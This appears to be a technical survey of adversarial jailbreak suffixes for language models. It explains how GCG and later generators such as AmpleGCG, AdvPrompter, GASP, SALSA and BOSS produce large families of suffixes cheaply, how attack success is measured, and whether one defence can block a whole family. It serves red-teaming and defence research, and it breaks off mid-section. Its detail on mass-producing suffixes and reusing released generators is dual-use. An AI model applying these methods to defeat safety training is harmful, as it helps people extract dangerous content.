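# Families of adversarial suffixes: producing many at low cost, averaging and ensembling attacks, and testing whether one defence blocks them all

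## What adversarial suffixes are, and what it means to block a family of them

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that a user adds after a request to make a language model comply when it would otherwise refuse. Many suffixes look like noise, mixing word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, including material on weapons, fraud and abuse. Developers then give the models safety training so that they refuse requests for harmful content, such as instructions for building a bomb. Adversarial suffixes work against this training. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

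People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand, as elaborate scenarios. Automatic search had worked poorly because a prompt consists of discrete tokens (the word pieces a model reads), which can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's colour can. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search method that did work, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Much of the later research on suffixes builds on it.

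Anyone who can run such a search once can run it again from a different random start and get a different string. A suffix family is the set of all suffixes that one procedure can produce, including those nobody has sampled yet. A defender needs to know whether a defence blocks the whole family or only the members already seen.

### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG leaves the request as it stands and changes only the tokens after it. To tell whether a change helps, the search needs a score, and Zou and colleagues used this loss:

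loss = −log p(affirmative opening | request + suffix)

The affirmative opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The probability that the model begins its answer with exactly this opening is p, the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given the tokens before it. The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1, and about 13.8 when p is one in a million.

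The attack's target is an opening that agrees to the request, rather than a whole harmful answer, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on and supply the content. Targeting one specific harmful text would tie the suffix to a single request and a single wording of the answer, when many wordings would do. Targeting only the first word would be too broad, because a suffix that changed the subject and asked for a joke would also make the model say "Sure" without producing anything harmful.

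GCG then repeats a short cycle. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix tokens, which gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement at each position would lower the loss. It shortlists the most promising replacements at every position, draws a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist, and runs the model with each swap to compute the true loss. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the suffix for the next cycle.

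GCG is close to an older method, AutoPrompt, which fixes one position in advance and compares replacements only there. This difference had a large effect in tests by Zou and colleagues. When they tried to make the open model Vicuna-7B output particular harmful strings word for word, GCG succeeded on 88% of them and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

A low loss still does not guarantee a jailbreak. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, looked at suffixes that scored well and failed, and found that the loss on the very first token of the opening had stayed high. The model began with a word like "Sorry" and continued in that vein. (They went on to train a suffix generator, a model that outputs new suffixes without a fresh search, 200 of them in about four seconds.)

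### Universal suffixes and transfer

A universal suffix works on many requests, including ones that weren't used to find it. Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that lowered the total loss over several requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They used 25 requests for the search and tested the result on 100 others. The attack succeeded on 98% of these with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

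*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that some GCG suffixes are markedly more universal than others, meaning that they generalise better to unseen requests. According to *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, even a suffix that GCG optimised for only one request on one model can work on other requests and other models. A defender therefore cannot assume that a suffix works only on the request and model it was found for.

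GCG needs gradients, which require access to a model's weights. To attack a closed commercial system, an attacker therefore runs the search on an open model and tries the resulting suffix on the closed one. The source model is the one whose gradients or answers are used to find the suffix, and the target model is the one on which the suffix is tried. Transfer is success on a target model other than the source. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco models. It succeeded on 47.4% of 388 test requests on GPT-3.5, 29.1% on GPT-4 and 1.8% on Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT models were vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

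Those targets are old, and later evidence on transfer is less favourable to the attacker. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Strings optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that direct GCG attacks also work less well as models grow. A high success rate on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 is therefore weak evidence about a current flagship, whose developer may also have added defences that the small model lacks.

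An attacker need not put adversarial tokens at the end of a prompt. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG to produce prefixes and also moved the adversarial tokens within the prompt, and success rates changed substantially. A defence that stopped every suffix in a family would still need separate testing against the same kind of string elsewhere in the prompt.

### What an attack success rate counts

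The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which at least one allowed attempt draws a harmful answer. ASR therefore depends on how many attempts the tester allows, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They examine a published comparison in which GCG scored 31% and a rival method 89% on the same model. GCG had one answer per request, while the rival had 392 and needed only one success among them. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success on each would count as a success about 98% of the time, so the two scores are weak evidence of which attack is better.

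ASR also depends on the judge, the classifier or person deciding whether an answer counts as harmful. The simplest judge searches for phrases like "sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, used this judge to make their results comparable with earlier ones, but acknowledged that it produces both false positives and false negatives. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran GCG on 50 requests and scored the answers with three judges: refusal keywords, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model using a written rubric to rate how specific and convincing each answer is.

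| Target model | Refusal keywords | Trained classifier | Model with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 24% | 28% |

No fixed correction converts one column into another. If a judge recognises a share t of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, it will measure a true success rate of a as t·a + f·(1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because t and f differ between the two models, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. Similarly, if a defence changes the style of a model's answers, the measured ASR can change even when the true success rate doesn't.

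### One at a time, or all together

"Can a defence stop these suffixes?" has two readings, which differ in the order of "every" and "some".

- Suffixes are blockable one at a time if, for every suffix in the family, some defence stops it.
- Suffixes are blockable together if some one defence stops every suffix in the family.

If a single defence blocks every suffix in a family, then each suffix can be blocked on its own. The reverse does not follow, because different suffixes may need different defences.

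Both statements need a limit on false refusals, which are harmless requests that a defence blocks. Without one, a model that refuses everything would qualify as a perfect defence. The limit also matters in practice. Zou and colleagues noted that engineers almost never use the best defences against adversarial images, partly because they need too much computation and make the systems worse at their ordinary tasks. Because of the limit, a defender cannot always get from one reading to the other by combining defences. Ten filters that each block a different 0.5% of harmless traffic will together block 5%, which exceeds a limit of 1% even though each filter alone stays within it.

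Blocking a single known gibberish suffix is easy. A filter that rejects that exact string will almost never affect honest users, because they do not type it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did something similar in 2023. Zou's group had warned them before publishing its attacks, and WIRED reported that each company introduced blocks against the published attacks. Zico Kolter, a member of the group, then sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. "We have thousands of these," he said. Metz (2023), in The New York Times, also reported that the companies could thwart the specific suffixes, but that the researchers knew of no way to prevent all attacks of the kind. On their project's web page, Zou and colleagues said they expected some of the printed strings to stop working and considered the underlying problem unsolved.

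A list of known strings, however long, cannot show whether one defence can block a whole family. Suppose one filter compares each incoming prompt with the stored list, and another detects a property that the listed strings share. Both block 100% of the list, so that score cannot distinguish them. On a new string from the same procedure, the first filter fails, while the second works only if the string has the property.

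Testing a defence on a fresh sample of suffixes that nobody used in building it provides evidence of how well it works on new ones. The test can put an upper limit on the share of suffixes the defence misses, but it can't prove that the defence blocks every one. If a defence stops all of 300 independently drawn new suffixes, it could still miss up to 1% of such suffixes, at the usual 95% confidence. This limit applies only to the procedure that supplied the sample, so it no longer holds if an attacker switches to another.

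One argument that whole families of suffixes should be blockable comes from *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025), which proposes a filter that strips suffixes from prompts before the model sees them. The paper reasons that if a model can learn to generate working suffixes, the suffixes must follow some pattern, and another model must be able to learn to spot it. This is plausible for gibberish, which looks so unlike ordinary prose, but it does not hold in general. A theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that an efficient generator of harmful prompts can exist whose output no sufficiently fast filter can reliably tell from ordinary prompts. A single such generator defeats all the fast filters. The theorem rests on a cryptographic assumption, and it concerns a language model built for the purpose, which behaves almost identically to a given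 model but can unpack prompts that a fast filter cannot. It therefore refutes the claim that another model must be able to spot the pattern, but experiments are needed to establish how detectable the suffixes produced by GCG and its descendants are.

### What a small leak costs over many attempts

Suppose a defence lets through a share r of a family, and an attacker draws N suffixes from it at random. The chance that at least one gets through is

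1 − (1 − r)^N

as long as the attempts are independent and r stays fixed. A defence that stops 99% of suffixes has r = 0.01. Over 100 attempts it fails with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Over 400 attempts the figure is 98%. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 5%, the defence would have to stop about 99.95% of the family. A block rate that looks excellent in a table can be close to worthless against someone with a script.

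Some of the success that such a calculation attributes to suffixes may come from repeated attempts alone. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests without suffixes to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each. The rubric judge had found no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 it counted 50% of the requests as broken, and a rough reading by hand put the figure at 42%. The judge's mistakes also accumulate by the same formula, so a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will report a false success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries each. A fair test of a suffix family needs a control with the same number of attempts and no suffixes, and a judge whose error rate has been checked at that number of attempts.

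When attempts are dependent, the risk is usually lower than the formula gives. As an extreme case, suppose 1% of suffixes always get through and the rest never do. If an attacker draws 100 suffixes independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through, but trying a single randomly chosen suffix 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, because every try gives the same result. Near-copies of a suffix behave more like repeated tries than new draws, so the number of suffixes in an attack can greatly overstate how many independent chances it has.

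Requests also differ in how easily they are broken. Almost any suffix works on some, while hardly any works on others, and the resistant ones hold down the overall ASR as N grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model how the per-attempt success rate varies across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly as a constant times N^(−α), where a small α means many resistant requests. In one simulation (α = 0.4, β = 4), the average success rate per attempt is about 9%. If every request had that rate, practically none would remain unbroken after 100 attempts, but under their model about a quarter do. Using 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an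 average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, finds that the exponent drifts upward with N instead of staying constant. He therefore expects attacks on the most resistant requests to succeed somewhat faster in the long run than Feng and colleagues predict. His analysis separates the number of variants of a prompt from the number of answers drawn for each variant, since answers to the same variant share its difficulty. He tested random perturbations of prompts on five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and excludes step-by-step searches such as GCG from his theory, so it is at best a guide for suffix families.

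This all assumes the attacker draws suffixes blindly. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and searches again against it, can learn from each blocked attempt, so the real risk may be well above the formula's figure.

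## Producing many suffixes at low cost

A GCG search ends with one suffix because each cycle keeps only the candidate with the lowest loss. When Liao and Sun attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, one search went through about 192,000 candidates for a single request. If many of the discarded candidates would have worked, anyone who runs a search could get a small family of suffixes by saving them.

### Why low loss is a poor guide to success

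GCG's loss adds up a separate loss for each token of the affirmative opening. The loss for the fifth token, for example, is computed with the first four already in place, whether or not the model would have produced them. In a real attack, the model must generate those tokens itself. The first-token failure described earlier happens because a suffix can make the model almost certain to continue "Sure" in the desired way but still leave it very unlikely to begin with "Sure".

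An attacker might have two suffixes for an opening of 20 tokens. Under suffix A, the first token has a probability of 1% and each of the others 99%, so the loss is 4.6 + 0.2 = 4.8. Under suffix B, every token has a probability of 70%, so the loss is 7.1. GCG selects A because its loss is lower. But a model that always picks its most likely next token will almost certainly start some other way under A. Under B it will produce the whole opening, since no other token can have a probability above 30%.

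Suffixes with a higher loss can also succeed. Liao and Sun plotted the candidates from one search and found many such suffixes at every step. A low loss did make success more likely, so the loss is useful for guiding a search, but it is much less useful for choosing a single suffix at the end.

One remedy is to change the loss. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, give token i, whose own loss is Lᵢ, the weight

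wᵢ = exp(Lᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ/α)

so that the tokens the model is least inclined to produce count the most. The constant α sets how steep the weighting is. With α = 1, suffix A scores about 3.9 and suffix B about 0.36, which reverses GCG's ranking. Wang and Qi also penalise the word "I", because most refusals contain it. Their method succeeded on 99.5% of requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 66% for GCG, and the average number of queries fell from 534 to 41. The saving allowed them to study more than 250 suffixes per model.

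### Keeping every candidate

Liao and Sun did not change the loss but kept all the candidate suffixes, which they call overgeneration. In a pilot on 30 requests, they compared GCG's usual output with every suffix tried during the search, both for searches on a single request and for universal searches on 25 other requests together. They counted an answer as harmful only if it contained no refusal phrase and a trained classifier flagged it.

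| Target model | Search | ASR, lowest-loss suffix only | ASR, all kept candidates | Successful suffixes per broken request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | single request | 20% | 77% | about 12,300 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | universal | 23% | 83% | 129 |
| Vicuna-7B | single request | 93% | 100% | about 46,200 |
| Vicuna-7B | universal | 93% | 100% | 83 |

In the universal searches, Liao and Sun saved only the best candidate from each cycle to limit memory use and time, so these searches produced far fewer suffixes.

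The rise from 20% to 77% isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the first figure allows one attempt per request and the second allows trying every candidate, which no commercial service would tolerate from one user. The number of candidates that work is better evidence. In a later test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an average of about 12,000 of the 192,000 candidates, or roughly 6%, worked on each request that at least one candidate broke. At that rate, 50 candidates picked at random would include a working one about 96% of the time.

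The 12,000 suffixes are similar to one another, though. Each candidate in a cycle differs from the current suffix by a single token, so a filter that catches one may well catch thousands.

### Many searches, or a broader one

Running the search again from a new random seed gives suffixes that are less closely related, but each one requires a full search. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) ran GCG with 100 seeds on each of 100 requests, producing 10,000 suffixes for each model studied. Even at an optimistic six minutes per search, that takes about 42 days of computing per model.

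An attacker may need fewer searches if they can choose among the resulting suffixes. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, ran one search for each of 50 requests and then tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, suffixes used only on their own request succeeded 34% of the time, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of the requests. (An earlier abstract of this work, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, gave 92%.) On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

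Even a suffix picked at random from the 50 did better on average than the one GCG made for the request. This could not happen if GCG found the best possible suffix for each request. Huang and colleagues conclude that GCG's results are far from optimal and vary a lot by chance. When they repeated searches with ten seeds, the suffixes differed widely in strength. The request used for the search also mattered, since some requests consistently gave stronger suffixes.

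The 88% is somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues used the same 50 requests to choose the best suffix and to score it. With 50 requests, chance alone moves a score by about five points, and picking the highest of 50 scores favours suffixes that scored well by luck. This effect can't explain a jump from 34% to 88%, but it could account for a fair part of the 18% on Llama-3.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found the same spread in a larger sample of 1,200 suffixes, each made for one request against the small model Gemma-2-2B and then tried on 741 harmful requests. Most broke more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest broke 20 to 60%. The stronger suffixes had an unusually large influence on the last few tokens the model processes before it starts to answer. Rewarding this influence during the search made suffixes up to five times as universal in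 some cases, without extra computation.

The search itself can also use computing time more efficiently. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) introduced BOSS, a method that replaces one long search with several short ones, continues only the most promising, and picks the final suffix from all the results. Average loss is again a poor basis for the choice, because easy requests keep contributing to it after the suffix works on them. BOSS first shortlists the suffixes that reach a low loss on the largest share of the training requests, then ranks them by a mix of the average loss over all requests and the average over the hardest half.

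Xiao and colleagues applied BOSS to GCG and to two methods derived from it, I-GCG and GJO. They used 20 requests for the search and 200 for the test, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source model and seven other models as targets.

| Search method | ASR on the source model | Mean ASR on seven target models | Search time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% → 78.7% | 52.5% → 69.7% | 471 → 195 |
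| I-GCG | 29.8% → 66.8% | 52.7% → 69.3% | 410 → 172 |
| GJO | 64.3% → 82.7% | 59.1% → 71.6% | 340 → 166 |

Most of the improvement in transfer seems to come from using the new ranking to make the final choice. With GCG, using the ranking only for that choice gave a mean of 66.6% on the target models, compared with 57.0% when using it only to decide which short searches to continue.

The time saving is harder to interpret. BOSS and the ordinary search make the same total number of updates, and redistributing them should not by itself halve the time. The short searches may have run in parallel, in which case the total computation would be about the same. The prompt template also tells the model how to begin its answer, so the success rates are not due to the suffixes alone. The evidence from a second source model is unfinished, because the standard deviations in that table are labelled as placeholders.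 The direction of the effect is plausible, given how much GCG's results vary from run to run, but another group needs to confirm its size.

### Training a generator on the successes

All these methods still need a search for every new batch of suffixes. Liao and Sun avoided this by using the kept candidates to build a suffix generator, AmpleGCG, in three steps.

1. They ran GCG on 445 requests and kept every candidate.
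2. They tried the candidates on the target models and discarded those that either of two judges marked as failures. For 318 requests, suffixes remained that worked on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. The other 127 had resisted everything on Llama-2-7B-Chat.
3. They trained a language model, Llama-2-7B, on pairs of a request and a successful suffix, so that it would output a suffix when given a request.

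AmpleGCG generates suffixes using a decoding method that penalises similarity among the outputs. With 200 suffixes per request, it jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 99 of 100 test requests. None of its suffixes matched a candidate that GCG had tried, so it was not simply copying them.

In the same test, running GCG separately on each request and keeping all candidates broke only 16% of the requests and took 122 hours. It could not have broken more than 44%, because Liao and Sun had drawn 56 of the 100 test requests from the 127 on which this method had failed. Universal GCG is a fairer comparison. One six-hour search produced 257 universal suffixes that together broke 94% of the requests, so the generator's advantage in success rate is small. An attacker can reuse those 257 on any new request without further work, but the generator can keep producing new ones after a defender blocks the first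 few hundred.

Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, examined which parts of this recipe matter. AmpleGCG had started from a model already trained on ordinary text, and it was unclear whether that training helps a model write gibberish. It had also learned from a sample of 200 suffixes per request, and its filter often let through answers that didn't refuse but contained nothing harmful. They varied these choices one by one and measured the ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 suffixes per request.

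| Starting model | Training suffixes | Judge in the filter | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | sample | original | 78% |
| untrained | all | original | 74% |
| pre-trained | sample | original | 93% |
| pre-trained | all | original | 96% |
| pre-trained | all | stricter | 99% |

Pre-training clearly helps, by 15 points or more. Kumar and colleagues suspect that it lets the generator group similar requests and learn which suffixes suit each group. Using all the data and a stricter judge each added three points, or one or two of the 50 validation requests. The stricter judge did no harm even though it removed about 1.6 million training pairs.

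The last row is the recipe for AmpleGCG-Plus. Kumar and colleagues compared it with AmpleGCG under a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if two judges agreed that the answer was harmful. With 100 suffixes per request, the ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 81% to 90%. On a separate set of requests, with different topics and wording, it rose from 79% to 96%. Under the original judge alone, the first gain would have been only three points, from 93% to 96%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from answers that were actually harmful rather than merely compliant.

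The gains on closed models were smaller in absolute terms. With 200 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG-Plus jailbroke GPT-4 on 12% of 50 requests, compared with 6% for its predecessor. On GPT-4o, the rates were 18% and 16%, a difference of one request.

### Generators that aim at readable suffixes

Gibberish stands out by its perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and high for noise. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) found in *AdvPrompter* that GCG's universal suffixes for Vicuna-7B had an average perplexity of about 91,000, while suffixes from their own generator, also called AdvPrompter, averaged 12.

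AdvPrompter gets there by changing the objective. It minimises

Σ (1/t) · (−log p_target(token t of the opening)) + λ · (−log p_base(suffix | request))

The first sum is GCG's loss with token t weighted by 1/t. This puts more weight on the earliest tokens, which is another way to address the first-token problem. The second part is the loss an ordinary language model assigns to the suffix as a continuation of the request, so it grows as the suffix becomes less natural. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

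Training alternates between two steps. First, a search builds a suffix for each training request word by word, taking candidate words from the generator and favouring those with a low objective. Then the generator trains on these suffixes, which makes it propose better words in the next round. Training requires the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

AdvPrompter's readable suffixes were less effective against the better-defended model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They succeeded on 1% of test requests with one attempt and 7.7% with ten, compared with 33% and 87.5% on Vicuna-7B. Training the generator first on suffixes found against another model raised the Llama-2 figures to 12.5% and 46.1%, but the suffixes were then less readable, with an average perplexity of 159. Kumar and colleagues also tried AdvPrompter on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that its suffixes could still look unnatural.

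A readable suffix can also change what the request means. In an example from Paulus and colleagues, the suffix turned a request for help carrying out cyberbullying into a request for help recognising it. The model gave a harmless answer, but a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted it as a success. AdvPrompter's overall success rates were 10 to 15% lower with a stricter judge.

*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) uses only the target model's answers, as an outsider would have to. Its generator first learns from readable suffixes written by another language model. For each request, it then produces a pool of suffixes and represents each one as a point in its internal space, where similar suffixes lie close together. A statistical model (a Gaussian process) uses the points already tested to predict how well the untested ones will do and how uncertain each prediction is. The method repeatedly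 tests the most promising suffix and updates the predictions. Finally, it trains the generator to make suffixes that did well more likely than those that did badly. The search only picks among suffixes the generator has already written, so its main benefit is reducing the number of queries.

GASP's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. With ten attempts per request on Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 1% of requests according to refusal keywords, 34% according to the established rubric judge StrongREJECT, and 71% according to Basani and Zhang's own judge, which had also guided the training. A generator trained with one judge will tend to score well with it, so the 34% is the more trustworthy figure. The evidence on readability is better. In a survey of 52 people, 79% rated GASP's prompts the easiest to read among those of four methods.

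### SALSA, a generator that ignores the request

AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter and GASP all tailor the suffix to the request. In *SALSA* (November 2026), Rajput and Subramanyam asked whether this is necessary. Their generator is not given the request and outputs suffixes for use with any request.

It learned from only 1,686 suffixes, taken from the public data behind *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. About three quarters were made against Gemma-2-2B. Rajput and Subramanyam removed duplicates and starting strings but kept suffixes from the middle of a search as well as final ones. They list no filtering step that removes failed suffixes.

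The generator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that train together. The encoder turns a suffix s into a probability distribution q(z | s) over a list of numbers z, called the code. The decoder turns a code back into a suffix, one token at a time. Training maximises

E[log p(s | z)] − β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the suffix from its code. KL measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, and β sets its weight. The second term spreads the codes of real suffixes over roughly the region that the standard normal distribution covers. To get a new suffix, one draws a random code from that distribution and decodes it. Both networks are small LSTMs, an older type of network, so this takes very little computation.

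With 100 suffixes per request, SALSA succeeded on 96 of 100 test requests against Llama-2-13B-chat and all 100 against Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. AmpleGCG-Plus had success rates of 99%, 100% and 100% against the same three models. With one suffix per request, SALSA's success rate against Llama-2-13B-chat was only 5%. Against GPT-4o, SALSA's success rate was 45%, compared with 22% for the better of two versions of AmpleGCG-Plus.

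As a control, Rajput and Subramanyam skipped the generator and drew 100 suffixes per request at random from the 1,686 training examples. This broke 32% of requests on GPT-4o. They argue that a generator that had only memorised its examples could at best match this figure, so their generator's 45% must come from new suffixes that work.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, a generator that only memorised examples would also beat uniform drawing if it produced the stronger ones more often. Second, the 13-point gap could be due to chance. If the two results on 100 requests are treated as independent samples, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if there were no real difference. A stored list of 1,686 strings may therefore be nearly as good an attack on GPT-4o as the trained generator, at least until somebody blocks the list.

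### What the cost figures include

Rajput and Subramanyam timed several methods on Llama-2-13B-chat. GCG took 367 seconds per prompt, while AmpleGCG-Plus took 3.46 seconds and SALSA 0.041 seconds to produce 100 suffixes. SALSA is about 85 times as fast as AmpleGCG-Plus and about 9,000 times as fast as GCG, but only in the last step, generating the suffixes. The table below separates the work an attacker does once from the work needed for each new request.

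| Method | One-off cost | Cost per new request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate search | none | 6 minutes (Rajput and Subramanyam) to 73 minutes (Liao and Sun) |
| GCG, universal suffix | 6 hours (Liao and Sun) to 8 hours (Xiao and colleagues) | none |
| AmpleGCG | searches on 445 requests, then filtering and training | 4 seconds for 200 suffixes |
| AdvPrompter | 16 hours on two data-centre GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter target | 1 to 2 seconds per suffix |
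| SALSA | a collection of suffixes, then training two small networks | 0.041 seconds for 100 suffixes |

Basani and Zhang report that GASP trains 1.75 times as fast as AdvPrompter.

The initial searches can take a long time. At 73 minutes each, the searches behind AmpleGCG would take about 540 hours on one GPU. SALSA avoided this work by using data that others had published from about 1,400 searches, which would take six days at six minutes each (perhaps less, since the source models were small). But only one team has to run the searches, and only once. Kumar and colleagues released both their generator and its training data, so a later attacker can download AmpleGCG-Plus without repeating the searches.

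The timings also leave out the time needed to send each suffix to the target model, wait for the answer and check whether it is harmful. If this takes one second per suffix, an attack with 100 suffixes takes about 103.5 seconds with AmpleGCG-Plus and 100.04 seconds with SALSA. SALSA generates the suffixes 85 times faster but shortens the whole attack by only about 3%. Querying the target can also cost money. Rajput and Subramanyam did not repeat their GPT-4o test with other random seeds because each repeat meant paying for another 10,000 answers.

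Generating suffixes therefore no longer limits the attacker in practice. The remaining limits are the number of attempts the service allows, the price of each attempt, and the chance that repeated failures draw attention to the account.

### What SALSA's bound proves

Rajput and Subramanyam offer a mathematical reason why a generator should inherit the strength of its training examples. Let J(s) be the share of requests that suffix s breaks, a number between 0 and 1. If someone draws suffixes from a distribution r, their average success is

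Succ(r) = Σ r(s) · J(s)

Write p for the generator's distribution and a for the distribution that picks uniformly from the training list. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences:

d = ½ Σ |p(s) − a(s)|

The distance d is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no suffix. The claim is that |Succ(p) − Succ(a)| ≤ d.

The proof starts from the difference in average success, which is Σ (p(s) − a(s)) · J(s). Some suffixes are more likely under p than under a, and others are less likely. Both distributions add up to 1, so the total excess in the first group equals the total shortfall in the second, and each is d. Since J(s) is between 0 and 1, the first group adds between 0 and d to the sum, and the second adds between −d and 0. The total therefore lies between −d and d.

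The theorem is correct but gives little support to the results. Nobody measured d, and the bound concerns average success with one suffix, while the headline figures are for requests broken by at least one of 100 suffixes. For N independent draws, the corresponding bound is 1 − (1 − d)^N. With d = 0.05 and N = 100, this is 0.994, so the theorem would allow almost any difference between the two success rates.

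Even for single suffixes, the bound is weak at realistic success rates. If the training suffixes succeeded on 5% of requests on average, as SALSA's own suffixes did on Llama-2-13B-chat, a generator at a distance of 0.05 could fail every time and still satisfy the bound.

The most serious difficulty is that new suffixes, which are the reason for training a generator, weaken the bound. Every suffix that isn't on the training list has probability zero under a, so d is at least as large as the share of new suffixes in the generator's output. If all the suffixes are new, d = 1 and the bound is uninformative, because two numbers between 0 and 1 always differ by at most 1. One could compare the generator with everything GCG might produce, instead of with the 1,686 examples, but that distribution is unknown and a small sample isn't enough to determine how far the generator is from it.

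The theorem also applies to defences if J(s) is how often a suffix s gets past a filter. It guarantees similar block rates on the stored list and the generator's output only when d is small, so it can't replace a test on newly generated suffixes.

### Which models these attacks have faced

Most of the target models above are old. Vicuna-7B, Llama-2, Mistral-7B and the tested version of GPT-4 date from 2023, and GPT-4o from 2024. Researchers still often use them so that they can compare their results with those in earlier papers.

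Rajput and Subramanyam tried SALSA on three newer models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B, the latest of which came out in late 2025. It succeeded on every request with all three. These are open models without the extra filters of a commercial service. The experiment had no control in which the attacker repeats the bare request 100 times, and repetition alone had succeeded on about half of the requests when Nguyen and colleagues tested it on Llama 2-7B-Chat. The result therefore shows that the newer models were not safe under 100 attempts, but it does not show how much the suffixes contributed.

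Xiao and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small closed model from 2025. GCG succeeded on 44.8% of requests, and BOSS raised this to 56.7%. Basani and Zhang report that GASP's readable suffixes succeeded 59% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all their tests of closed models cost about $5. Huang and colleagues designed a search that also suppresses the internal signal that makes a model refuse. Their best single suffix, found on Llama-3, succeeded on 66% of requests to o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. On o1-mini, a slightly older model, a single suffix succeeded on 43% of a second set of requests, and allowing 50 suffixes raised this to 71%.

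SALSA and BOSS, the two newest of these methods, have no published results on models released in 2026. The closest evidence is that strings from small open models failed to transfer to GPT-5 when Hofer and colleagues tested them, though those tests concerned prompt injection.

Two studies from 2026 trained or searched directly against the target model instead of relying on transfer. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a generator of prompt-injection suffixes by trial and error, with about 19,200 attempts against each reasoning model. Paulus and colleagues had tried this kind of training in 2024 and found it ineffective. *FlipJev* (2026) uses only the target's outputs to search for suffixes that reverse a model's decision, for example about an email. A run of 2,000 queries takes about two minutes and costs about $0.10. Its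 targets return decisions instead of chat answers, so this price doesn't directly apply to models trained to refuse.

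## Checking that the suffixes really differ

A generator that outputs 200 suffixes in four seconds may have produced 200 different attacks or 200 slight variants of the same one. If they are variants, a defence that blocks all 200 has been tested against little more than one attack.

Whether two suffixes really differ depends on the defence. A filter that rejects text with high perplexity stops two strings of gibberish even if they have no token in common. But if a filter compares prompts with a stored list, it needs a separate entry for each suffix, even when two suffixes differ by a single token. A defender could choose a set of candidate defences and record which of them stop each suffix. Suffixes with the same record are interchangeable for that defender, however different they look. Most published measures instead compare the strings, their meanings or the requests they work on.

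### Edit distance and the number of working suffixes

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. "Cat" and "cart" are at distance 1. Liao and Sun averaged this distance over all pairs of suffixes in a set. They also counted the distinct suffixes that worked on each broken request. These are their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

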